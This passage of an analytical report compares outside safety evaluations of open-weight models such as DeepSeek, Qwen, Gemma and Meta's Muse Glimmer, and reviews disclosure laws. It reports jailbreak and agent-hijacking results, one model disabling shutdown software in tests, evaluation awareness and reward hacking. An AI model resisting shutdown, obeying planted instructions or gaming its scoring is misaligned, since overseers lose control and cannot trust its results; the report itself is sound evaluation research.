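Outside testers have focused most on DeepSeek. CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested the security of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, and also covered political narratives. According to NIST, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone other than the user plants instructions for a model that can use tools. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow these instructions. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that in one hijacking test, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that R1 tried to leak login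 codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

The comparison isn't quite even. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, without DeepSeek's filters. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 have no public weights, so CAISI must have used them through a service, which may have added safeguards. The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the study, but NIST's announcement combines its results with those of the closed models. Filters could explain some of the difference between 94% and 8%, but probably not all of it.

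CAISI has not published a comparable security result for DeepSeek's next generation. It tested V4 Pro in April 2026, but NIST reports only on the model's cost and its capabilities, which CAISI placed about eight months behind the frontier. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that low-skilled attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged.

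DeepSeek later commissioned an outside evaluation of an updated version, V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the evaluators designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the evaluators' pay did not depend on the results. These terms gave the evaluators more freedom than METR had with gpt-oss, when OpenAI had to approve METR's account. DeepSeek still chose and paid the evaluators, so readers have to trust that it would have accepted an unfavourable report.

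Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested V4.1 Flash without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests where it received a warning. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

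| Outside test | DeepSeek model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | R1-0528 | Complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak |
| Knight and colleagues | R1 | Risk score 78.05 out of 100, over-refusal score 0.06 |
| Chang and colleagues | V3.1 | Attack success 18.07% with single prompts, 79.65% in conversations |
| Hasan and Biswas | 32B model trained on R1's output | Unsafe answers to 15.69% of harmful prompts, refusals of 0.13% of harmless ones |
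| *Security Stress Test* | V4 Pro | Safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of tests |

The rates range from about 16% to 100%, so no single number describes how often DeepSeek's models give harmful help. But testers with different prompts, judges and interests found that these models rarely refuse harmless requests and that their safeguards are weak against attack. That agreement makes the conclusion more convincing than any one of their figures.

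### Cisco's conversations

Chang and colleagues tested models from every developer in this report except Ai2. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, chosen at random from a private database. They then used automated conversations, usually five to ten turns long, to pursue 96 harmful goals with five strategies each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model more than two years old at the time, acted as both the attacker and the judge.

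| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 times |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 times |
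| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 times |

The figures are attack success rates. Cisco sells AI security software, ran the study with one of its own products and recommends extra protection of the kind it sells. It benefits if open-weight models look unsafe, though this doesn't make the results wrong. The prompts are private, so nobody else can rerun the tests. Chang and colleagues warn that the judge may have made mistakes and that repeating the tests may not give identical results.

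They conclude that the models can't maintain their safeguards over a long conversation. Part of the increase may have a simpler explanation, which is that a conversation gives the attacker more tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For gpt-oss-20b, with $p = 0.0635$ and eight tries, this gives 41%, close to the measured 39.66%. For Qwen3 32B it gives 66%, well below the measured 86%, so the extra tries probably don't explain the whole increase for that model. Tries aren't independent, because a model that has refused a request once will often refuse it again. A fairer comparison would allow as many single-prompt attempts as there are turns in a conversation.

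Gemma's result is the hardest to interpret. Chang and colleagues attribute its small increase to Google's emphasis on safety, but they tested only the 1-billion-parameter version. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation or give useless answers, and the attack would then fail for reasons unrelated to safety training. They suggest comparing models of different sizes in future research.

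In another outside test, ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, scored the guardrails of 17 open models. Phi-4 came first with 84 out of 100, and Gemma 3 came last with 57. These results partly agree with Cisco's, where Phi-4 also tied for the lowest attack success rate on single prompts. But Gemma did best in Cisco's conversation tests, so whether a buyer chose it would depend on which of the two results they saw.

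The number of conversations is also unclear. Chang and colleagues give a total of 499 across all the models, or about 62 each. But they report a success rate of 94.78% for one strategy against Mistral Large 2, which is only possible with at least 115 conversations. The 499 is therefore probably the number per model, which would give Gemma's 25.86% a margin of error of about 4 points instead of 11. Outsiders could settle the question if Cisco published its raw results.

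### The audit of 21 models

Outsiders can check Hasan and Biswas's audit much more easily. It uses four public prompt sets, Hasan and Biswas have published their replication materials, and their results include 95% intervals. They collected more than 7.1 million answers and had two models judge them. These are some of the OR-Bench results for models not discussed earlier:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
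|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.88% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |

A refusal score for one Llama model is a poor guide to another's, although Hasan and Biswas conclude that safety behaviour is fairly stable within a model family. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.67%, and Llama 3.3 70B refused almost none but gave more unsafe answers. Llama 3.3 70B also stood out for its compliance in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests.

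The audit also reports its results in enough detail for readers to find a probable error. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so the share that a model refuses must be a multiple of 0.4%. The audit gives 4.22% for Llama 3 8B, which instead matches 19 out of 450, the number of safe and unsafe prompts together. The other XSTest rates in the table fit the same denominator. If Hasan and Biswas divided by the wrong total, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on safe prompts would rise to 7.6%, and the smaller DeepSeek model's rate of unsafe answers would rise from 12.44% to 28%.

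Like Cisco's study, the audit includes no Olmo model, although Ai2's safety results are the easiest to reproduce.

### Why the results disagree

The results from the audit's two judge models correlated far more closely on over-refusal (0.990) than on harmful answers (0.356). On ToxiGen, the Llama judge labeled Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts as harmful, while the Qwen judge labeled 1.12% as harmful. Their labels differed mainly on answers that gave indirect help or began with a warning.

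One of the researchers read 50 XSTest answers on which the judges had disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those numbers add up to 88, but the total could be at most 50 if the judges gave different labels each time and agreement meant choosing the same label. The check is therefore weak evidence that the Llama judge is better.

Judges may also follow different definitions of harm. Röttger and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, without a system prompt, fully answered 64% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. In the audit, the figure for a Mistral 7B model was 2%, or 4.5% with the corrected denominator. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, but the definitions probably matter more. Röttger and colleagues counted any full answer to an unsafe prompt, whereas the audit's judge counted only answers with harmful content, so a developer could truthfully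 report either figure.

Results for Qwen3 32B vary widely between sets of prompts, even when each test consists of a single message. Cisco's prompts succeeded 12.7% of the time. In Ai2's tests, with reasoning switched on, the model gave unsafe answers to 32.7% of HarmBench requests and failed to refuse 87.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. Some of this range comes from different judges and definitions of success, but WildJailbreak's prompts are also designed to be harder to recognise as harmful.

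Tests with the same name may use different prompts. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 40 tests, mostly on existing datasets, on over 50 models. Its version of Do-Not-Answer has 768 prompts, while the original has 939, and it uses 946 of the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. If a score is labelled only "Do-Not-Answer", an outsider therefore can't tell which prompts to run.

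The difficulty of the prompts may also explain why Deniz and colleagues found in *aiXamine* that open models can match or beat proprietary ones on safety, while CAISI and Gray Swan found open models much easier to attack. Many of the safety prompts in *aiXamine* are direct requests from public datasets, which developers have had years to train against. A model can reliably refuse those requests and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

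Researchers also must decide how to handle answers that don't follow instructions. In *aiXamine*, "I do not know" passes a hallucination test but fails an over-refusal test. Deniz and colleagues note that many evaluators publish neither their rules for such cases nor the answers they collected, so readers can't tell how much the rules affected the score.

Cisco later repeated its comparison of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%. Models therefore rank differently on the two tests, and longer attacks don't always work better.

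**Settings.** In the same study, turning on reasoning cut the success rate of adversarial conversations against Grok 4.1 Fast by more than 40 percentage points, or roughly half. Cisco's researchers found no model card or public benchmark that reported such differences. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3 32B in Ai2's tests, so outsiders can't guess which mode is safer.

Test results can depend on the hosting provider, since many testers pay a company to run open-weight models for them. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a comparison of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics test across hosts. The model scored 93.3% on most hosts, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on a host that serves compressed models. Azure had been running old software that ignored the requested reasoning level, and its score rose to 93.3% after the problem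 was fixed.

This was a maths test, so it didn't measure how much safety scores vary between hosts. But the same fault could easily affect those scores, given how much reasoning changed the results for Grok and Qwen3. A host can also add filters or a system prompt.

Testers can at least record which host they used. Ubicloud, a cloud company, lists the provider for each model in its safety study and states that its connection added no system prompt, filter or sampling change. Ubicloud accessed DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's service in China, so its results may include any filtering DeepSeek does there. Chang and colleagues say they used online services or local copies but do not list which they used for each model.

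A developer's service can also change during a study. Fangcun tested DeepSeek through DeepSeek's public service between 4 and 25 October 2026, but the version named in Fangcun's report came out on 17 October, so some of the early tests presumably used an older version. With downloaded weights, Fangcun could have kept the model fixed.

Quantisation means compressing a model's weights. Willison writes that he knows it affects a model but finds the effect hard to measure, and that even knowing a host's level of quantisation may not be enough to predict the model's performance. The host that scored 36.7% used heavily compressed models, which probably explains its low score. The result of a safety test on a compressed copy could differ from the developer's for the same reason, so outsiders need to name the exact file they tested.

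OpenAI publishes a compatibility test that hosts can use to check whether they run gpt-oss correctly, including tool use. Developers could do something similar for safety by releasing a small set of harmless and mildly harmful prompts with the model's original answers. Hosts and testers could then check whether their copy behaves like the developer's before they compare safety scores, and the developer could keep its more dangerous prompts private.

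## What the reports leave out

Meta published its technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, on 26 October 2026, more than two months after releasing the model's weights. The paper compares the model with Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 on two properties that developers seldom report: how an agent handles its user's private information, and how often someone else can hijack it with planted instructions. Gemma 4 had the lowest failure rate on both. Google doesn't publish these figures for Gemma 4, so readers have to get them from a competitor.

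Most developers leave out other things besides tampering and dangerous-capability tests. Several studies have counted how often model cards discuss risks at all, but readers can learn little from those counts about which tests are missing.

### How many cards discuss risks

Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and searched their cards for words from 12 risk categories based on a NIST framework. All but two models had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these words its card contained.

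Rao and colleagues studied model cards of every kind from July 2024. They used a text search to find sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse, and GPT-4o to extract the individual risks. Its output matched human labels on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. They excluded roughly 85% of the risk sections because they had no substance, which left 9,668 cards, or 2.1% of the total. The equivalent figure in a 2022 snapshot was about 13%.

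The fall is probably due more to automation than to growing carelessness. The number of cards with real content more than doubled between the two snapshots, but the total number of cards grew 14-fold. Some software libraries now create a card automatically and fill its risk section with placeholder text. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence about Google or Alibaba.

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, asked whether developers who evaluate a model's performance also document its risks. They started with 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face and discarded placeholder text. About 15.9% of the models had some kind of evaluation, and 2.2% had risk documentation. For the main analysis, they kept only models with public training data and a known size. The regression used 7,092 models, but the abstract gives 7,902, probably because two digits were swapped.

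In that sample, the odds of risk documentation (the chance that a model has it divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 149% higher for models with an evaluation. Given the sample's overall rates, and ignoring the study's other variables, this corresponds to risk documentation for about 14% of models with an evaluation and 6% of those without. Most evaluated models therefore still had no risk documentation. The link may exist because conscientious developers do both, not because testing leads people to write about risks.

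| Study | Cards or models | Share with safety or risk content |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | 75.2% have safety-specific fields |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, July 2024 | 13.9% have a risk section, 2.1% one with real content |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, June 2024 | 2.2% have risk documentation |

The two large studies used different methods and got nearly the same figure, so it is fairly trustworthy for Hugging Face as a whole. Chae and colleagues' figure is much higher, partly because they looked at popular models, many from large companies, and partly because they searched for a field or a keyword, which is much easier to find than a real description of a risk.

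Rao and colleagues also compared the risks that developers describe with harms in a public database of AI incidents. Malicious use accounted for 4% of the risks in model cards but more than 22% of the recorded incidents. Bias and toxicity accounted for 44% of the risks and 27% of the incidents. The database covers all kinds of AI, including warehouse robots, so the shares needn't match for language models. But a gap this large suggests that developers write much more about a model's own failures than about deliberate misuse.

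### What a count can't show

Chae and colleagues publish their keywords, and some are poor signs of safety content. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "capabilities" also counts towards information security. A card that advertises a model's "reasoning capabilities" would therefore count in both categories. These are the two most common categories, found in 256 and 288 of the 500 models. In Meta's Muse Glimmer card, the phrase "synthetic data generation" would count towards obscene and abusive content.

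The list also omits "refusal", "jailbreak", "toxicity" and "deception", so a developer could publish a full table of refusal rates and barely raise its keyword count. The study describes no other measure of safety content, so the 75.2% figure probably depends on keywords too.

Even with a perfect keyword list, counting matches wouldn't show whether a passage describes a test or a warning, or whether a result was good or bad. "We did not test for bias" counts the same as a BBQ score. Google's and Meta's cards have higher keyword counts than Qwen's, which is evidence of how the companies write, but only weak evidence of how much testing each did.

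An automatic search for section headings can easily miss a section with an unusual name. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names.

To measure content directly, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models read the public documents for each of 50 models and vote on whether they covered a list of topics. The 50 models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these topics was worth four points per model, so if scoring was all or nothing, the documents did not cover deception for 37 models, hallucinations for 31 and child safety for 29.

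The ranking partly reflects the scoring weights. Sycophancy is worth only two points, so it could have lost at most 100 points in total and could not have reached the top three even if every developer had ignored it. According to the project's website, AI Transparency Atlas, the scoring is all or nothing, so a sentence on jailbreaks can earn as much as a detailed study. Llama 4 Maverick scores 60% for safety evaluation there, although Meta published no technical report for it.

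Casper and colleagues used a better method on a much smaller sample. They read each document and graded how much it said about a safeguard, from no mention, to one to three sentences, to a paragraph, to a whole section or paper. The grades measure length rather than quality, but they separate a passing remark from a substantial account.

### Properties that developers seldom test

The table classifies the safety material for three recent releases. "Reported" means the developer gives a score, and "mentioned" means it discusses the subject without giving one. "None found" means the safety results don't appear to cover the subject, though the developer may have tested it or published results elsewhere.

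| Property | Muse Glimmer card | Gemma 4 card and report | Olmo 3 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse over several turns | None found | None found | None found |
| Prompt injection | Reported | None found | None found |
| Other agent behaviour, such as confirming irreversible actions | Mentioned | None found | None found |
| Reward hacking | None found | None found | None found |
| Deception and evaluation awareness | None found | None found | None found |
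| Privacy when acting for a user | Reported | None found | None found |
| Safety in less-used languages | Mentioned | None found | None found |
| Harmful content in written reasoning | None found | None found | Mentioned |
| Safety of compressed copies | Mentioned | None found | None found |

The table omits Qwen3, which has no safety evaluation, and Mistral Large 4, which has only a chart of cyber refusals. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists three cybersecurity benchmarks among the model's agent abilities, next to coding. These scores could help someone judge how useful the model would be to an attacker, but readers looking for a safety section could easily miss them.

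Meta tested Llama 3 for misuse over long conversations in 2024, but it reports no such result in the Muse Glimmer card. This is a serious gap because Cisco's attacks succeeded much more often in conversations than with single prompts.

Prompt injection is the hijacking by hidden instructions that CAISI and Gray Swan also tested. Meta measured it with a benchmark called Siren AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Qwen3.6. In the technical report, Meta labels this rate "ASR@5", which normally means that at least one of five attempts succeeded. Meta leaves out the "@5" in the model card. If the five attempts were independent, the chance of success for a single attempt on Muse Glimmer would be

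$$1-(1-0.284)^{1/5} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5%. Someone who compared the card's 28.4% with another developer's single-attempt rate would make Muse Glimmer look more than four times as vulnerable as it is.

Meta also lists policies on asking before irreversible actions and staying within the limits of the software around the model. It gives no scores for either, though a mistake could delete a user's files.

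**Privacy.** The CIMemories benchmark tests what a model reveals to third parties when it acts on someone's behalf. It measures violations, which are details the model revealed but should have withheld, and coverage, which is how much of the appropriate information it passed on.

| Model | Violations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 26.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 53.4 | 66.9 |

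Violations and coverage need to be read together, like violation and over-refusal rates, because an agent that revealed nothing would have no violations but be useless. Muse Glimmer has half as many violations as Qwen3.6 with only slightly lower coverage. Gemma 4 has the fewest violations but also passes on the least of the information it should share.

Memorisation is whether a model can repeat personal details or long passages from its training data. CIMemories doesn't measure it, and Meta's card gives no figure for it, even though the training data include information from Meta's own products and services. An outsider can try to extract memorised text from the weights but can't check it against private data.

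**Reward hacking, deception and evaluation awareness.** Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, as Fangcun suspected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash of doing. This makes the model's other safety scores less reliable.

Meta gives no results for deception, reward hacking or evaluation awareness in the Muse Glimmer card. It reported low deception rates and little reward hacking for the larger Muse Spark, but Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model.

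The smaller model, Muse Glimmer, could have inherited some of this behaviour. Meta trained it on records of Muse Spark completing tasks, keeping only those with a reward above a threshold. If Muse Spark had fooled the scoring on a task, that record would have had a high reward and passed the filter. Meta describes cleaning steps that remove formatting faults, leftover scores and references to Muse Spark's identity, but none that detects reward hacking. Muse Spark's good results are some reassurance, but they can't replace a test of Muse Glimmer.

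Some older documents cover multilingual safety testing better than the newest ones. Meta tested Llama 3's safety in several languages, as Alibaba did for Qwen2 and DeepSeek for R1. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on more than 100 languages and warns that it hasn't evaluated all of them. The model's technical report includes two multilingual benchmarks, but both measure ability rather than safety.

Ai2 leaves written reasoning out of its scores for Olmo 3. This reasoning is a particular concern with Muse Glimmer because users can shorten it but can't turn it off. Two of the command-line programs that Meta recommends also print it on the screen.

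Meta checked its two compressed copies of Muse Glimmer only for accuracy, which fell by an average of 0.2% and 1.0%. Refusals could change a lot without affecting these averages. Most people with an ordinary computer will run a compressed copy, since the full model needs 64 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### Why developers leave results out

The effort required is a good explanation for why small developers leave out safety information. Individuals made nearly 88% of the usable models that Chakraborti and colleagues counted, and larger teams were more likely to document risks. Hugging Face's guidance divides the work of writing a card among developers, managers and specialists in social effects, which is a lot of work for one person.

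For large companies, cost explains only some of the gaps. Muse Glimmer has three precision levels, four reasoning strengths and more than 100 languages, which makes over 1,200 combinations, too many for any developer to test thoroughly. But a company that can afford to train the model can also afford to run a few hundred harmful prompts on the compressed copies, or to test a sample of languages. Ai2, with a much smaller budget, published separate results for ten safety benchmarks.

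Developers have a better excuse for leaving out deception and evaluation awareness, which are hard to measure because a model may hide them or behave differently when it recognises the test. They can't cite a lack of good tests for omitting prompt injection, multi-turn misuse or hallucination, because established tests exist for all three. Hallucination was missing for 31 of Mamirov and colleagues' 50 models.

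Competition could discourage disclosure, since a developer has little to gain from publishing bad results if its rivals don't publish theirs. The best statistical evidence comes from a study of 789 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Chakraborti and colleagues found that the odds of risk documentation were 53% lower for each standard deviation increase in accuracy, and that companies were less likely than others to document risks. However, only about 69 of the models had any risk documentation, and the analysis included more than 20 variables, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The study also included only models with public training data, which excludes most large developers' official releases.

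Competitive pressure evidently doesn't prevent all unfavourable disclosure. Meta published two safety comparisons in which Gemma 4 had fewer failures than Meta's own Muse Glimmer. Meta may have found these results easier to publish because Qwen3.6 did worse than Muse Glimmer on both.

Direct evidence shows that developers test more than they publish. Meta withheld its content-safety rates for Muse Glimmer. It also tested whether the model could help attackers overcome practical obstacles to chemical and biological weapons, but published only the resulting rating of "moderate or lower". DeepSeek's late safety results for R1 are another example.

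Developers of other kinds of open-weight model also leave safety work out of their reports. For *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), researchers asked the developers of ten video models about unreported safeguards against fake intimate imagery. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, so the responses can't show how common unpublished testing is. They said they had filtered the training data and tested whether the model could produce sexual content, but didn't say how much data they had filtered.

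Unpublished testing probably explains more of the six developers' gaps than cost does, at least for ordinary refusal tests, but it doesn't explain why they keep the results private. One possible reason is that disclosure can help people who want to misuse a model. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which concerns child sexual abuse material, warns that a model card describing safeguards helps responsible users choose a model but also helps offenders find one without them. This is a reasonable argument against publishing a detailed list of weaknesses in that area, but it is much less convincing as a reason for withholding privacy scores or results by language.

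A simpler explanation is that developers rarely have to justify leaving a test out of a report. Mamirov and colleagues point out that documentation is largely voluntary, that no common standard specifies what it must contain, and that users have no practical way to check whether it is complete. Many open-weight models are also exempt from legal documentation duties.

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card with a space for anything the developer didn't test or tested too little, including checkboxes for languages, tool use and long-term misuse. Filling it in would take a few minutes and reveal no test prompts. Readers could also tell whether the developer never tested a property or tested it without publishing the result, which they can't do with most of the "none found" entries above.

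## What laws and company policies require developers to publish

EU law requires Google to publish a summary of the data it used to train Gemma 4, but not the model's violation rate. Laws that require safety testing mostly apply to models that take far more computing power to train, and developers send many of the results to a regulator instead of publishing them.

### Europe's duties and the open-source exemption

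The EU AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ* is whether a model took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, so publishing weights alone can bring a developer under the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, lists four main duties:

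| Duty | Who receives the information | Do open-source models have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results | The AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities, on request | No |
| Documentation of capabilities and limitations | Companies that build the model into their own products | No |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Nobody in particular | Yes |
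| A summary of the training content | The public | Yes |

The only document the Act makes every developer publish covers training data, not safety. The exemption therefore makes little difference to what the public can read about testing. Without it, Alibaba or Google would have to give evaluation results to the AI Office on request, and the office would have to keep them confidential. The exemption from the second duty matters more, because many people who download open weights build products with them and would otherwise have a right to documentation of the model's limitations.

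To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence has to let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the European Commission adds that the developer can't charge for the model. Qwen has a fairly clear claim because Chae and colleagues found that most of its models use the standard Apache 2.0 licence. Llama's claim is weaker because Meta wrote its own licence, which includes a policy restricting some uses.

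Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) describes full or partial exemptions for research models and open-source models. Ai2 has a strong claim to an exemption and probably has the fewest legal duties of the six developers, but it publishes the most detailed safety results.

### When a model loses the exemption

Open-source models lose the exemption if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act associates with the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses this risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is not among the most capable.

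A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. Figures from the developers' technical reports give these estimates:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
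| Qwen3 32B | 33 billion | 36 trillion | $7.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

Only the Llama model is above the EU threshold. The estimates leave out fine-tuning and any computing power used to generate training data with a larger model, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

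Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of models above the threshold to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It does not require developers to publish the results, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

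Meta has until 2 August 2027 to make Llama 3.1 comply with the EU AI Act, because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025. Newer models must comply when they are released. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google and Mistral as signatories, but Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Ai2 were not on the list in September 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign. Meta argued that the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.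 Meta still has to comply with the Act by other means.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the chapter. A signatory has to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a systemic-risk model, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days if it first receives an interim report. The full report contains:

- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with the tests, the scoring method and any human baselines
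- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities drawn out as fully as possible
- the system prompt and the topics on which the model should refuse instructions

A report like this would answer many of the questions Google left open about Gemma 4. However, it concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a developer could comply without measuring over-refusal or everyday stereotyping.

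The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. This exemption resembles Google's reason for testing Gemma 3 less.

The Code addresses some problems specific to open weights. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. This standard is demanding for open-weight models because outside testers have quickly undone such safeguards.

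Signatories also have to give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Releasing the ordinary weights isn't enough if a less restricted version exists. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, so this measure could lead to more public evidence than the Model Report does.

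Mistral Large 4 might fall under these rules. It has a trillion parameters, but its training compute depends on how many of them it uses per token and how much text Mistral trained it on. If its training compute is above the threshold and Mistral didn't persuade the Commission to exempt it, the AI Office should have a safety report far more detailed than the refusal chart in Mistral's release post.

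### California, New York and China

California's frontier transparency law, SB 53, comes closest to requiring the information readers of model cards would want. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building SB 53*. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as well as transparency reports that summarise each model's capabilities, risk-assessment results, outside evaluations and safeguards. Developers must also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments.

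The law applies only above $10^{26}$ training operations, ten times the EU threshold. Even Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the law's threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes full duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a lighter report for those that meet only the compute threshold. Ai2 would therefore have lighter duties than Google even if it trained a model that large.

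In *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, California's legislature states that models from smaller companies or models "behind the frontier" may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

New York's RAISE Act also targets large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it did not apply when the six developers released the models compared here.

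China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as focusing more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangerous capabilities. Companies must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities, but some models, such as Qwen3, still have no published safety results. DeepSeek voluntarily disclosed much more in its outside assessment of V4 Pro 0813.

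### Company frameworks

Several developers, including Meta, have written their own policies for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta published no assessment of the Llama 4 models against its policy, and that the policy did not commit Meta to publishing one.

Meta has since published severe-risk ratings for Muse Glimmer, although it inferred two of them from a larger model. This suggests that Meta now assesses at least some open-weight releases for severe risks.

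Google's practice is less clear. Google refers to its Frontier Safety Framework in the Gemma 4 report but doesn't state how close the model came to any of the framework's danger levels. It may have applied the framework in full and kept the results private, or relied on tests of Gemini. When Özcan and colleagues reviewed Mistral in July 2025, its framework covered only the filtering of users' prompts and included no capability testing.

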